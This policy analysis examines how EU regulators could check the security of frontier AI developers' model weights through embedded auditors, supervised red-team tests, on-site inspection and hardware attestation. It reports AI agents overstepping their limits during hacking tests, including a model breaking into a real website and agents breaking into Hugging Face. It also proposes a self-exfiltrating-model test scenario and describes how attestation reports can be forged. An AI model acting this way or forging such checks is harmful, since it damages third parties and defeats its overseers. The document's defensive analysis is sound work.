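On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people at the company for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review. The assessors may talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

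Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He quotes Apollo's interview rule, under which Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In a security audit, this rule would do less harm than it seems, because an auditor who hears about a shared emergency password can look for it.

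Fear of dismissal would do more harm, because an administrator who worries about losing their job won't mention the password. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

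None of the tasks announced for these evaluators focuses on protecting model weights from theft. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest, because it covers the company's risks, incidents and practices in general. A security audit could use the same access arrangements, but the AI Office can't treat the presence of embedded evaluators as evidence of good security.

### Who pays and who chooses

The most serious objection to private audits is that the audited company usually picks and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients. Financial rules often treat an auditor's independence as threatened once a single client provides 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. Specialist AI auditors could easily pass that threshold because there are so few frontier developers.

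A limit on fees would not catch every conflict of interest. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Anthropic's fees would be a tiny share of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion, but Accenture has a wider interest in the success of its partner's products. Goodfire raises a different doubt, because a reviewer that might one day be for sale has reason to stay on good terms with a potential buyer. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

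The best arrangement is for the regulator to choose the auditor, or at least approve it, and for the provider to pay. British financial regulators can already order a bank to commission a review from a "skilled person" they approve, or appoint one themselves and bill the bank. The EU's Digital Services Act is weaker because it lets very large platforms choose their own auditors for yearly audits. But it bars fees that depend on the result, restricts the other services an auditor may sell to the platform, and requires a platform that publishes a redacted report to send the Commission the complete one.

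The AI Act gives the AI Office no power to require an outside security audit of this kind. The Office could still announce which auditor qualifications and contract terms would lead it to give weight to an attestation. Developers would then have a reason to hire auditors on those terms.

The choice of criteria matters as much as the choice of auditor. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have argued for safety standards that industry develops alongside government oversight. Developers know the technology best, but if the standard is lenient, even an independent auditor will approve weak defences.

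### Who is qualified

Few people understand both AI development and the methods of intelligence services, and many of those who do have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and limiting recent employees to narrow technical roles. They also propose accreditation for auditors and an oversight body that inspects their work and can withdraw their credentials.

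The shortage is less severe for security than for testing what models can do. Researchers told NPR that model tests often fail to predict behaviour outside the test. Security auditors have had decades to learn how to check access records and locks, and penetration-testing firms already exist. Both would need to learn where developers store model weights and how they use them, which seems easier than inventing a new science of evaluation.

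The number of auditors is a separate problem. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right about auditing a whole company, but a security audit is narrower. Six people working for four months could spend about 13 person-days on each of the 38 ways of attacking model weights that RAND identified, enough for a serious look at most of them.

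### A checklist and a state attacker

An audit against a list of controls can confirm that those controls exist and work, but an intelligence service may use a route the list leaves out, such as a chip flaw that nobody else knows about. A pass is therefore weaker evidence that a provider could stop an intelligence service than that it could stop an ordinary criminal group. Suppose half of all providers could stop an intelligence service, and all of them pass the audit, along with 80 per cent of the rest. A pass would then raise the AI Office's confidence that a provider could stop such a service only from 50 to about 56 per cent. If half could stop a criminal group, and all of them passed but only 20 per cent of the rest did, a pass would raise the Office's confidence that a provider could stop the group from 50 to about 83 per cent.

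A failed checklist audit is much more informative than a passed one, because a provider that cannot control its staff accounts will not stop a foreign spy. These audits therefore work well for identifying weak providers but not for certifying strong ones.

Auditors could learn more by testing a specific claim than by working through a checklist. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. For security, the claim could be the provider's Security Goal, for example that the ten-person team in the Code's glossary could not copy the weights. The auditors would look for a way to copy them within that team's means, and the attestation would state which attackers they had considered. Their conclusion would still rest on reasoning unless someone attempted the theft.

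### The auditor's own files

Auditors also create another place from which sensitive information can be stolen. They keep notes, screenshots and samples of records, often for years, and these can be more detailed than the final report. In 2017, the audit firm Deloitte confirmed that intruders had reached its email system. An auditor that serves several AI developers would hold an archive much like the one providers worry about the AI Office holding.

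If auditors use company laptops and offices, as METR does at Anthropic, their notes can stay on the provider's systems, which largely solves this problem. But the provider could then read or delete the notes. Auditors can at least detect changes by keeping a cryptographic hash of each file, and they should treat a missing file as a finding.

The AI Office also has to decide where the full report is kept. If the auditor sends it straight to the AI Office, the provider cannot soften it, but the auditor and the AI Office then both hold copies. If each had a 5 per cent chance of a breach each year, the chance of at least one copy leaking in a given year would be almost 10 per cent. If officials instead read the report at the auditor's premises and took away only their conclusions, the chance would stay at 5 per cent. It would fall further if the auditor left the report with the provider instead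 of keeping it, but officials who wanted to read it would then have to ask the company they were investigating. In every case, the auditor could send its attestation directly to the AI Office.

Outsiders can also cause accidents. OpenAI has described a hacking test by an outside company in which a set-up mistake gave the models access to the internet. The fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. Auditors who only read records and interview staff are unlikely to do such damage. A provider can reasonably require auditors who bring attack tools to use dummy weights.

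## Red-team tests supervised by financial authorities

An auditor can conclude that a theft would probably fail, but testing that conclusion requires someone to attempt one. The EU already requires its most important banks to undergo staged attacks supervised by a public authority. The rules specify who may carry out the attacks, how long they may last and who reads the results.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), is the law on the financial sector's resistance to computer failures and attacks. Its Article 26, reproduced in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires selected institutions to hold a "threat-led penetration test" at least every three years, on the live systems they use for business. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation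 (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the steps for these tests and follows the European Central Bank (ECB)'s *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a handbook for simulated attacks. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains how the ECB applies the rules to the large banks it supervises.

### Following a chain of weaknesses

The legal name for a DORA test is "threat-led penetration test", but it is a red-team exercise. The testers start from a goal, such as being able to send payments in the bank's name, and look for any permitted route to it rather than examining one system.

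The testers first collect information about the bank's staff, suppliers and computers, and prepare tools for that target. They may then send a deceptive email or telephone the help desk to get control of one employee's computer. From there they move to more valuable machines until they reach the goal. Each system on the route might pass its own penetration test, because an attacker can get in without a software flaw, for example when a help desk resets a password for a convincing caller.

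### Preparation in secret

The authority starts a test by notifying the bank and naming a test manager with at least one alternate. The bank appoints a small control team, the only staff besides top management who know about the test. Its members need to be senior enough to hear of any alarm and to stop colleagues from calling the police over a staged attack. The bank's other defenders, the "blue team", are not told because they would be unusually alert if they expected an attack. If the secret gets out, the authority may refuse to recognise the test.

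The bank has three months to send a project plan and six months to send a scope document, which its board must approve. The document lists the bank's critical functions, such as processing payments, and explains why any are left out of the test. The ECB suggests including at most about ten functions. For every system in scope, the control team sets at least one "flag", an objective that the testers try to reach, such as reading a protected database. The authority then approves the scope, which would make it hard for a bank to limit the test to its best-defended systems.

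The bank hires the testers but cannot sign the contract if the authority considers them unsuitable. A red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. The largest banks must use external testers. Other institutions may use their own staff but must use external testers for every third test. The European Commission allows exceptions where no firm meets all the criteria, so it evidently expected qualified testers to be scarce.

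When a bank hires its own red team, the conflict of interest is milder than when it hires an auditor, because a red team builds its reputation by breaking in. The bank can still make the testers' job harder by withholding information or arguing for a narrow scope.

### Choosing the attackers to imitate

Before the attack, a second outside firm spends about four weeks finding out what real attackers could learn about the bank. It looks for leaked passwords, vulnerable software, revealing posts by employees and ways into the buildings. It also profiles the groups most likely to attack and proposes scenarios based on them.

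The control team's leader selects at least three scenarios, with advice from the intelligence firm, the testers and the test manager. Together, the scenarios must cover an interruption of service, tampering with data and a loss of confidential information. One may imitate a threat that nobody has yet seen. The authority approves the intelligence report, and later the testers' detailed attack plan.

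### The live attack

The attack on the bank's live systems lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers report weekly to the control team and the test manager. They may not threaten or bribe employees, destroy equipment without authorisation, or attack systems outside the agreed scope.

Real attackers may have many months, so the control team can give the testers a "leg-up", meaning information or access that lets them continue when they are stuck. Suppose the testers spend six weeks failing to trick any employee into revealing a login. The control team gives them an ordinary employee account, and two weeks later they can send payments. The bank learns that its staff resisted for six weeks, but also that one careless employee could be enough to let an attacker send payments. The testers must record every leg-up, because the result would otherwise be misleading.

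Attacking live systems could crash a payment system or corrupt data, so the control team may halt the test at any time. The control team could also mistake a real intruder for a tester during the weeks of testing, so the testers log all their actions for the team to check.

### Replay, repairs and attestation

When the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders about it. The testers have four weeks to report how they attacked and what they found. The defenders then compare each step with what they noticed at the time and with their logs. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, both sides replay it together. They also hold a joint exercise, known as purple teaming, in which they can try routes the testers had no time to explore.

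Once the authority has accepted both reports, the bank has eight weeks to send a summary and a remediation plan. The plan gives the cause of each weakness, the proposed repair, its expected completion date and the staff responsible. At the ECB, the bank's regular supervisors receive the results and follow up on the repairs.

Finally, the authority issues an attestation that the test met the legal requirements. Other authorities can rely on it instead of demanding their own tests. The attestation must give the dates, the functions in scope, the length of the live attack, whether internal testers took part and which documents the authority examined. It does not have to state whether the testers reached a flag, so a bank where they reached every flag can receive the same attestation as one where they reached none. The ECB says the test "will not result in a 'pass or fail'".

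If the preparation takes the full six months and the other steps take their usual or maximum times, the process lasts about 62 weeks.

### The documents the authority receives

The authority sees much more than the attestation. The delegated regulation requires three of the documents to omit sensitive information if the authority asks.

| Document | Sensitive content | Provision for omitting it |
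| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope document | Critical functions, the systems behind them, outside suppliers, preliminary flags | None |
| Threat intelligence report | Exposed passwords, vulnerable software, ways into buildings | None |
| Red team test plan | Each expected attack route and planned leg-up | None |
| Red team report | Routes that worked and failed, vulnerabilities, their causes | At the test managers' request |
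| Blue team report | What the defenders detected, with log entries | At the test managers' request |
| Test summary | Routes, flags, vulnerabilities, outline of repairs | At the authority's request |
| Remediation plan | Every shortcoming, with the date of its repair | None |

The testers' full activity logs, the data they collected and the details left out of the reports normally stay with the bank or the testers. The testers must securely delete any passwords and keys they obtained. But the control team must give the test manager any information about the test on request, so the bank cannot lawfully withhold a detail on the grounds that it is dangerous.

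The bank also has no right to insist on omissions. The legal definition of sensitive information includes anything that an attacker could readily use against the bank's systems. A broad reading would remove most of a red team report. The ECB gives machine names and network addresses as examples, and under that narrower reading, the description of each vulnerability stays in the report.

The rules give the least protection to the documents that might help a thief most. The intelligence report and the attack plan describe routes into the bank before anyone has started repairing them, and while most of the defenders do not know about the test. The summary is also due on a fixed timetable, whether or not the bank has closed the gaps. EU lawmakers were more careful in the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires the fullest report on an exploited flaw only after a fix is available.

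The parties also agree at the start to use encrypted email and online data rooms. They use a code name instead of the bank's name wherever possible, though this gives little protection against a reader who can recognise the bank from its functions and suppliers. Staff of the authority, and experts it hires, owe professional secrecy under Article 55 of DORA, according to Advisera's *Full Text of DORA Regulation*. They may pass information on only where EU or national law provides for it, according to Springlex's *Article 55 Professional secrecy*. When a bank operates in several countries, however, authorities there that observe the test also receive the scope document, summary, remediation plan and attestation.

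### What tests have found

The EU rules do not require anyone to publish results, so outsiders know little about how banks perform. The Bank of England, which has run a similar scheme called CBEST since 2014, publishes anonymised summaries. Recurring weaknesses, few of which take ingenuity to exploit, include badly stored passwords, accounts with more access than their owners need, systems without the latest updates, and monitoring that fails to notice the testers.

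CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, gave a more detailed account of one test in February 2023. Its red team had attacked a large operator of critical infrastructure at the operator's request. The testers moved between several of the operator's sites undetected, even when they deliberately tried to provoke a response from the defenders. An extra login check kept them out of one sensitive system, and they had a workable plan to enter another but ran out of time. A report saying only that they did not enter the second system would have been accurate but would have hidden its weakness.

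The case illustrates a common criticism of these exercises, which is that testers, unlike attackers, work to a timetable. Another criticism is their cost, which the ECB gives as its reason for expecting a test only about every three years.

### What failed attacks prove

Testers who reach a flag provide strong evidence of weakness, because they can show the route, but their failure to reach one is much weaker evidence of strength. Suppose each attack has the same chance *p* of succeeding, whatever the outcome of the others. The chance that *n* attacks all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* for which this chance is at least 5 per cent is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which statisticians call the 95 per cent upper bound.

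| Failed attacks, with no successes | Upper bound on the chance that one attack succeeds | Chance that at least one of four real attacks succeeds, if the bound were the true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% | 98% |
| 10 | 26% | 70% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 33% |

The bound is not an estimate of how secure a company is. A company that has survived three attacks may be almost impossible to rob, but three attacks are too few to show this. At one test every three years, a bank would need about 90 years to collect 30 results, or about 30 years if the three scenarios in each test counted as separate attacks.

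Even these figures overstate the evidence from real tests, which are not independent. The same firm often runs all three scenarios against the same network in the same months. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a provider has a flaw the firm does not know how to find. After 30 failed attacks by the firm, the chance is still 30 per cent. Using different testers would reduce that chance more than repeating the test.

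Testers are also weaker than many real attackers. Three people working for 12 weeks put in 36 person-weeks, about a sixth of the 217 or so that the ten-person team described in the Code would put in over five months. Testers are also banned from using bribery and threats, the methods an intelligence service would use to recruit an employee. The results apply only to the systems as they were during the test, and one badly configured new server could make them obsolete.

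If testers are given a leg-up, such as an employee's account and a map of the network, and still cannot reach their target, their failure is stronger evidence of security than the failure of outsiders who never got past the login page.

A regulator can learn more from how the defenders react than from how many flags the red team captures. In the earlier calculation, a thief needed 12 days to copy a model's weights slowly enough to avoid an alarm. Defenders who normally detect and remove an intruder within five days would stop the thief before the copying finished, while a month would be too slow. The authority can use the blue team report to calculate how long the defenders took, and publishing that number would not reveal which alarm went off.

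### Comparing DORA with the Code of Practice

The Code asks signatories for little more than "frequent red-teaming", subject to the qualifier "as appropriate".

| | DORA test | Red-teaming under the Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency | At least every three years | "Frequent", with no number |
| Live attack | At least 12 weeks | No minimum length |
| Testers | Minimum experience; outsiders only for the largest banks | The provider's own staff may do it |
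| Choice of attackers | Outside firm proposes scenarios; authority approves the report containing them | Provider names attackers in its Security Goal |
| Secrecy from defenders | Required | Not specified |
| Results for the authority | Reports, summary and remediation plan | Reports from independent outside reviews, if any exist |

The Code is better on frequency, because a three-year interval is too long for a company that rebuilds its computing systems every few months. Even a single 62-week exercise could span several model releases. AI developers could have their own staff run short tests several times a year and outside testers run a longer one every year. The long test should be planned around the storage and networks that hold the weights, which usually outlast any one model, rather than around releases.

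The ECB designed its framework so that other sectors can use it, and EU authorities may adopt it voluntarily. The AI Office could therefore publish its own version without developing a new method. It could not order a provider to take a test, because Article 92 of the AI Act gives it access to the model but no clear right to attack offices, staff and login systems. But it could say in guidance that a supervised test would satisfy the Code's red-teaming entry, which would give signatories a reason to volunteer.

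### Who would supervise the test

Someone at the authority has to judge whether a scenario is realistic and a leg-up is fair. If the AI Office supervised tests of ten providers a year, about 12 tests would be under way at any time, because each lasts more than a year. With two managers per test and three tests per manager, it would need eight managers, equal to a fifth of its current AI safety staff.

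Central banks have trained test managers, and the ECB already assigns some tests of the large banks it supervises to national teams. The AI Office could ask to borrow managers in the same way. National cybersecurity agencies know more about foreign intelligence services, but some work closely with their own country's. An American provider might reasonably hesitate to show those agencies a working route to its weights, because they would have more use for a stolen model than a central bank would.

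The AI Office should also separate test managers from the officials who propose fines. The European Commission strongly encourages financial authorities not to let a test manager supervise the same bank during the test. If every flag the testers captured led directly to a penalty, a provider would look for the weakest testers it could get approved. The separation shouldn't be complete, though, because a provider that ignored a serious finding should face consequences. Under DORA, supervisors receive the results along with the repair plan, which seems the right compromise for AI developers too.

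Several AI developers may keep their weights with the same cloud company, which complicates supervision. DORA allows a "pooled" test, in which one exercise on a shared supplier counts for several financial institutions. A pooled test of a cloud company would avoid having several red teams attack the same data centre. The cloud company and the owner of any building the testers entered would have to agree.

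### Whether testers should reach the real weights

DORA requires tests on live systems, which is a reason to let testers try to copy a developer's real weights. A replica may have stricter settings than the original, and defenders may ignore alarms from a machine they know is a dummy. But while a bank can reverse most staged payments, a red team that copied real weights would have the model on its laptops, making them a target for attackers.

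Testers can get most of the evidence without taking that risk. The provider could put a 1,000-gigabyte file of random numbers in the same store as the weights, under the same access rules but with a different encryption key. The testers' goal would be to copy that file to a server the provider controls, which would test both the access controls and the alarms for large transfers. Only the control team should know which file is the dummy, or the defenders might guard it differently. To check that the real weights are no easier to reach, the testers could also try to gain read access to them and, if they succeed, prove it without reading or copying the file.

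The testers would still know the attack route. The ECB recommends contracts that hold them to security standards at least as strict as those of the company they attack. A small testing firm could hardly match a frontier developer's defences, so it should keep its notes on the developer's equipment, as METR does at Anthropic.

The scenarios would also need to change. Financial authorities allow one scenario based on a future threat, and for an AI developer the obvious choice is a model that tries to copy itself out. Testers could start with the same access that the company gives its own AI agents and try to move the dummy file. Any AI agents the testers used would need firm limits, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. The delegated regulation already requires "kill switches" that shut down the attack tools if they go outside the agreed targets or period.

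The AI Office would need a more informative attestation than the one banks receive. It could state how many flags the testers reached, how many of those they reached without a leg-up, how long the defenders took to respond, and whether a second team confirmed the repairs. A thief would learn from these figures which provider was weak, so the test manager should withhold the number of flags reached until the repairs are complete. Until then, the AI Office could learn the result at the weekly meetings without storing the attack route.

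## Inspection without handing over documents

Even a supervised red-team test leaves the authority with files that describe ways to break into the bank. If officials examined the evidence where it is kept and left without a copy, there would be no new file to steal. Arms control inspectors have worked this way for decades because governments want to check each other's sites without exposing their own secrets. Chip makers offer a technical alternative, in which a machine sends a remote party signed proof of the software it is running.

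### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and lets any member state request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state that it suspects of breaking the treaty. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carry out the inspection. Because the site may contain military or trade secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of the treaty's Verification Annex, lets the host and the inspectors negotiate how much the inspectors see, an arrangement called managed access.

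The host must allow "the greatest degree of access", but it may protect national security and confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. Among other things, it may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover displays, stores and equipment with shrouds, and log off computers;
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present;
- have the inspectors pick a set number of buildings or rooms at random;
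- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way. It might lift part of a shroud or let them look into a room from the doorway. It may not use the restrictions to conceal a breach. The inspectors must state in their report how much access they had and whether it was enough.

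OPCW inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. The host sees a draft of the report and can mark confidential information that it wants kept inside the OPCW, but the OPCW decides which changes to accept.

### What practice inspections have shown

The evidence on managed access in challenge inspections comes from exercises. No state had requested such an inspection in the treaty's first five years, according to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), the record of a workshop of 28 experts. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still called such inspections "uncharted territory". But at least eight countries had held practice inspections by 2002, and the OPCW has run exercises ranging from simple call-outs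 to full-scale trials.

Britain held its trials at government sites, mainly to learn how to protect secrets. The hosts concluded that they could offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive. The same is probably true of a developer's key store. The hosts also found that inspectors became suspicious when hosts were too helpful. In one exercise, the hosts confined an overly inquisitive observer to a small room, and he called a press conference to accuse them of concealing essential information.

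Shielding can also make a result hard to interpret. The OPCW's instruments use software that hides part of each chemical analysis. At the strictest setting it reports only yes or no, so the chemist cannot tell an exact match from a partial one, or even whether the machine is working. A developer could create the same problem with a dashboard that shows a green light beside "weights encrypted". Officials should ask to see the light turn red, for example after an engineer adds an unencrypted dummy file.

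### What a shroud can hide

In the workshop's fictional inspection, the host offers the inspectors access to 5 of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. If one room held evidence of a breach, the inspectors would have a one in three chance of seeing it. If the host could first exclude three rooms as too sensitive, it would exclude the room with the evidence, and the chance would fall to zero.

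Some participants thought random selection was the wrong method for a laboratory. According to Tucker, it works best for places that look alike and serve the same purpose, such as storage bunkers. Several participants preferred "informed" selection, in which inspectors walk past all 15 rooms with the doors open and then choose five to examine.

The main weakness of managed access is that inspectors can't tell whether a shroud covers a trade secret or a violation. The treaty forbids a host to conceal a breach, but a host already breaking the treaty may break that rule too. The workshop record describes managed access as offering inspectors "few if any benefits". It also predicts that a state with filled munitions on a site would refuse entry, because refusal would do it less harm than discovery.

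Officials who inspect an AI developer's security would be in a better position than chemical inspectors, who look for forbidden items that the host can cover. The officials would mostly look for defences that should exist, and they could treat a covered defence as unproven. Shielding could still hide gaps, such as an unregistered copy of the weights or a shared emergency password.

Advance notice is a bigger problem for AI Office inspectors than for chemical inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country before it must let them inside the site's perimeter. Chemical traces may survive that long, but an AI provider could close excess accounts in minutes and reopen them after the visit. Officials should therefore check the settings on the day and how they changed over the previous several months.

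### Managed access at an AI developer

The AI Act gives the AI Office no clear right to enter a provider's premises to examine a model, so on-site inspections would need the provider's consent. The simplest form is a reading room in the provider's European office, where officials could read full audit reports and lists of unrepaired flaws on paper that never leaves the room. Using paper also means the provider has no computer log of which pages the officials studied longest.

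Suppose ten providers each make two reports a year available in this way, and two officials spend three days on each. That takes 120 person-days, a little over half of one official's working year. It would also be less convenient for the officials, who could not check a passage months later without another visit or compare two providers' reports side by side.

An engineer could log in to live systems and open whatever the officials ask to see, while they watch the screen and take no copies. The provider could replace the names of servers and staff with codes beforehand. The officials must choose what the engineer opens, or the provider could show only what makes it look good. Since RAND warns that even a glimpse of a screen can reveal research methods, the provider could limit the session to access controls and alarms.

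Officials could choose records the way the workshop participants suggested choosing rooms. They would first see a list of every account that can reach the weights, with coded names and permissions, and then pick some to examine. Before picking, they could collect a cryptographic hash of each record, then use it to check whether the provider altered the record before showing it to them. This would not detect records that the provider falsified before the visit.

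If a provider refused to show something, the AI Office could require other proof, as the treaty does. For example, the provider might keep the location of its encryption keys secret but let officials watch a failed attempt to open the weights from an ordinary employee's account.

The provider would also want to check the officials' notes before they leave. Its security staff could ask the officials to replace a server's name with a code, but should have no right to remove a finding. If the two sides disagreed, they could seal the page in an envelope, sign it and leave it in the provider's safe until a senior official decided. Checking the notes would not stop officials from remembering some of what they read.

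The visits would need staff who can investigate computer systems, because most of the evidence at an AI developer is on computers. In 2002 the OPCW recruited no experts in forensic computing, and hosts could limit access to computer records.

### How remote attestation works

Confidential computing, which the Code lists as a defence for weights in use, relies on a trusted execution environment, an area that a processor isolates even from the machine's own operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the main elements of remote attestation, which typically goes as follows:

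1. As the environment starts, the processor computes a hash of each piece of software and combines it with the previous one. The final value, called the measurement, changes if anyone alters any piece.
2. The distant party sends a random number, so that the machine cannot answer with an old report.
3. The processor puts the measurement and the random number into a report and signs it with a secret key. A chain of certificates links that key to the chip's manufacturer.
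4. The distant party checks the signature and the random number, and compares the measurement with a list of approved software.

If everything matches, the remote party has evidence that the machine started with approved software in a genuine trusted execution environment. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the hardware, an up-to-date list and trust in the manufacturer. The measurement is usually taken at startup, so it may not change if an intruder later exploits a flaw in the running program.

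Frontier models run mostly on specialised AI chips, so protecting only the main processor is not enough. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes an encrypted channel that protects the weights as they move between a protected virtual machine and the AI chip.

### What attestation can show about weights

A provider can encrypt its weights and have a key server release the decryption key only to machines whose reports pass the check. An administrator who copied the disk would get an unreadable file. If the AI Office could check the reports from those machines and from the key server, it would have direct evidence, which a policy document cannot provide, that only approved code decrypts the stored weights.

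The reports would be of little use to a thief because a measurement does not reveal the code behind it. However, a report may also include the version of the chip's internal software, which could show that a known flaw has not been fixed.

The AI Office would still need to know whether the approved code is safe. If the code contained a flaw that let a user download the weights, every report could look correct even while the weights were being stolen. An auditor could read the source code at the provider's premises, build the program from it and record its measurement. The AI Office could then check remotely that the provider was still running the version the auditor had read.

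Attestation also covers only the machines that take part. If somebody copied the model during training, before the provider set up the key server, no report would show it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that the output of one chip may give auditors too little information, because the largest models use many. If 50,000 chips each sent a 5-kilobyte report every day, the total would be 250 megabytes, which software could check easily. But the AI Office would still need to establish that the provider had no other chips.

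Attestation also cannot show whether the provider checks its employees' backgrounds, whether guards watch every entrance to the data centre, or whether the managers who approve new code could be bribed.

A related design could help the AI Office evaluate models. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a trusted execution environment loads the test program, the test data and the weights, runs the test, and produces a proof that ties the result to those exact versions. The AI Office could confirm, without receiving the weights, that the model it tested is the one on the market. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* adds that the hardware's operator could not see the tests. That would reduce the need to switch off the provider's logs during an evaluation.

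It is unclear how soon developers could offer this evidence. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Nvidia documents the technology for its H100 and B200 chips, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not document using it when they run their models for customers. They may use it to protect their weights without saying so. *Beyond Training* estimates that providers could comply with a mandate within two to three years by adapting existing systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), however, concludes that attestation on AI chips still needs research and development before regulators can rely on it.

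### Attacks on the hardware

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that chip makers designed trusted execution environments mainly to resist software attacks. An attacker with physical access to the machine has a better chance of breaking them. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail on servers with recent Intel and AMD processors. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they intercepted data on its way to the memory chips and recovered secret keys, including keys that support attestation, which can be used to forge attestation reports.

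Intel and AMD replied that the technology is not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. When researchers find flaws that software can exploit, the manufacturers usually issue an update, and a remote party can reject reports from machines that have not installed it.

The manufacturers' reply is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company to guard its machines. It is less reassuring for the AI Office, because the provider or its cloud company has physical access to the machines, and the provider may have a reason to forge a report. Attestation is therefore better at exposing a careless provider than a dishonest one. A provider that rents its machines would probably need the cloud company's help to forge a report.

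A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would remove the need to trust the chip. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes the computation required as prohibitive, and the alternatives it discusses concern properties of a model, such as performance or fairness. There does not appear to be a working proposal for proving security compliance this way. Even if a proof about a security log took little computation, it would still depend on the log being accurate.

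### Whether EU law allows it

Under Measure 7.7 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a signatory must give the AI Office "access to" its unredacted Model Report. An official who reads every page in a reading room arguably has that access, because the Code gives only examples of how to provide it. Measure 1.4 uses the same word for the Framework.

Other passages suggest that the AI Office should receive the report itself. The European Commission's text refers to when a signatory "supplies" its Model Report, and some exemptions depend on the AI Office having "received" one. The Commission also tells providers in its guidelines to send Model Reports through EU SEND.

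The better reading is that on-site viewing could satisfy the Code if the AI Office agreed to it, but a provider could not insist on it. The AI Office does not appear to have said publicly whether it would agree. Even if it did, the provider would have to open the reading room by the day the model reached the market.

The Model Report does not have to include a provider's most sensitive details, such as exact settings or a year of scan results. The provider could send the report through EU SEND and offer those details in a reading room. Moving required content to the reading room without the AI Office's agreement would amount to redacting the report.

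On-site viewing fits less easily with incident reports, which signatories must "submit", and with formal requests for information. The European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755 normally requires digital delivery and has no rule on reading documents at the provider's premises. But the AI Office decides what to request, so it could first read the material on site, with the provider's consent, and then ask in writing only for the few facts it needs. Article 78 of the AI Act supports this approach because it limits requests to what is strictly necessary.

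Screen-only review has a firmer legal basis during an evaluation, when the Commission can demand internal access and Article 92 obliges the provider to supply requested information. Officials could therefore watch a live session remotely.

A signatory that uses confidential computing can cite attestation results in its Model Report, but it must still describe its defences in words. A provider that has not signed could offer attestation or a reading room as part of its case, and the AI Office would decide whether that was enough.

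Leaving documents with the provider would also limit public access. A newspaper could not use Regulation 1049/2001 to obtain a report that the Commission never held, though it could still ask for the officials' notes.

To fine the provider, the Commission would probably need copies of the decisive pages, because the EU courts would have to be able to examine the evidence. It could wait to collect them until it had a case, provided that the provider kept exactly what the officials had read and the AI Office held a hash of it. The Code's ten-year duty to keep detailed documentation does not cover security defences, so the AI Office would need the provider's written promise to keep the documents before its officials agreed to leave without copies.
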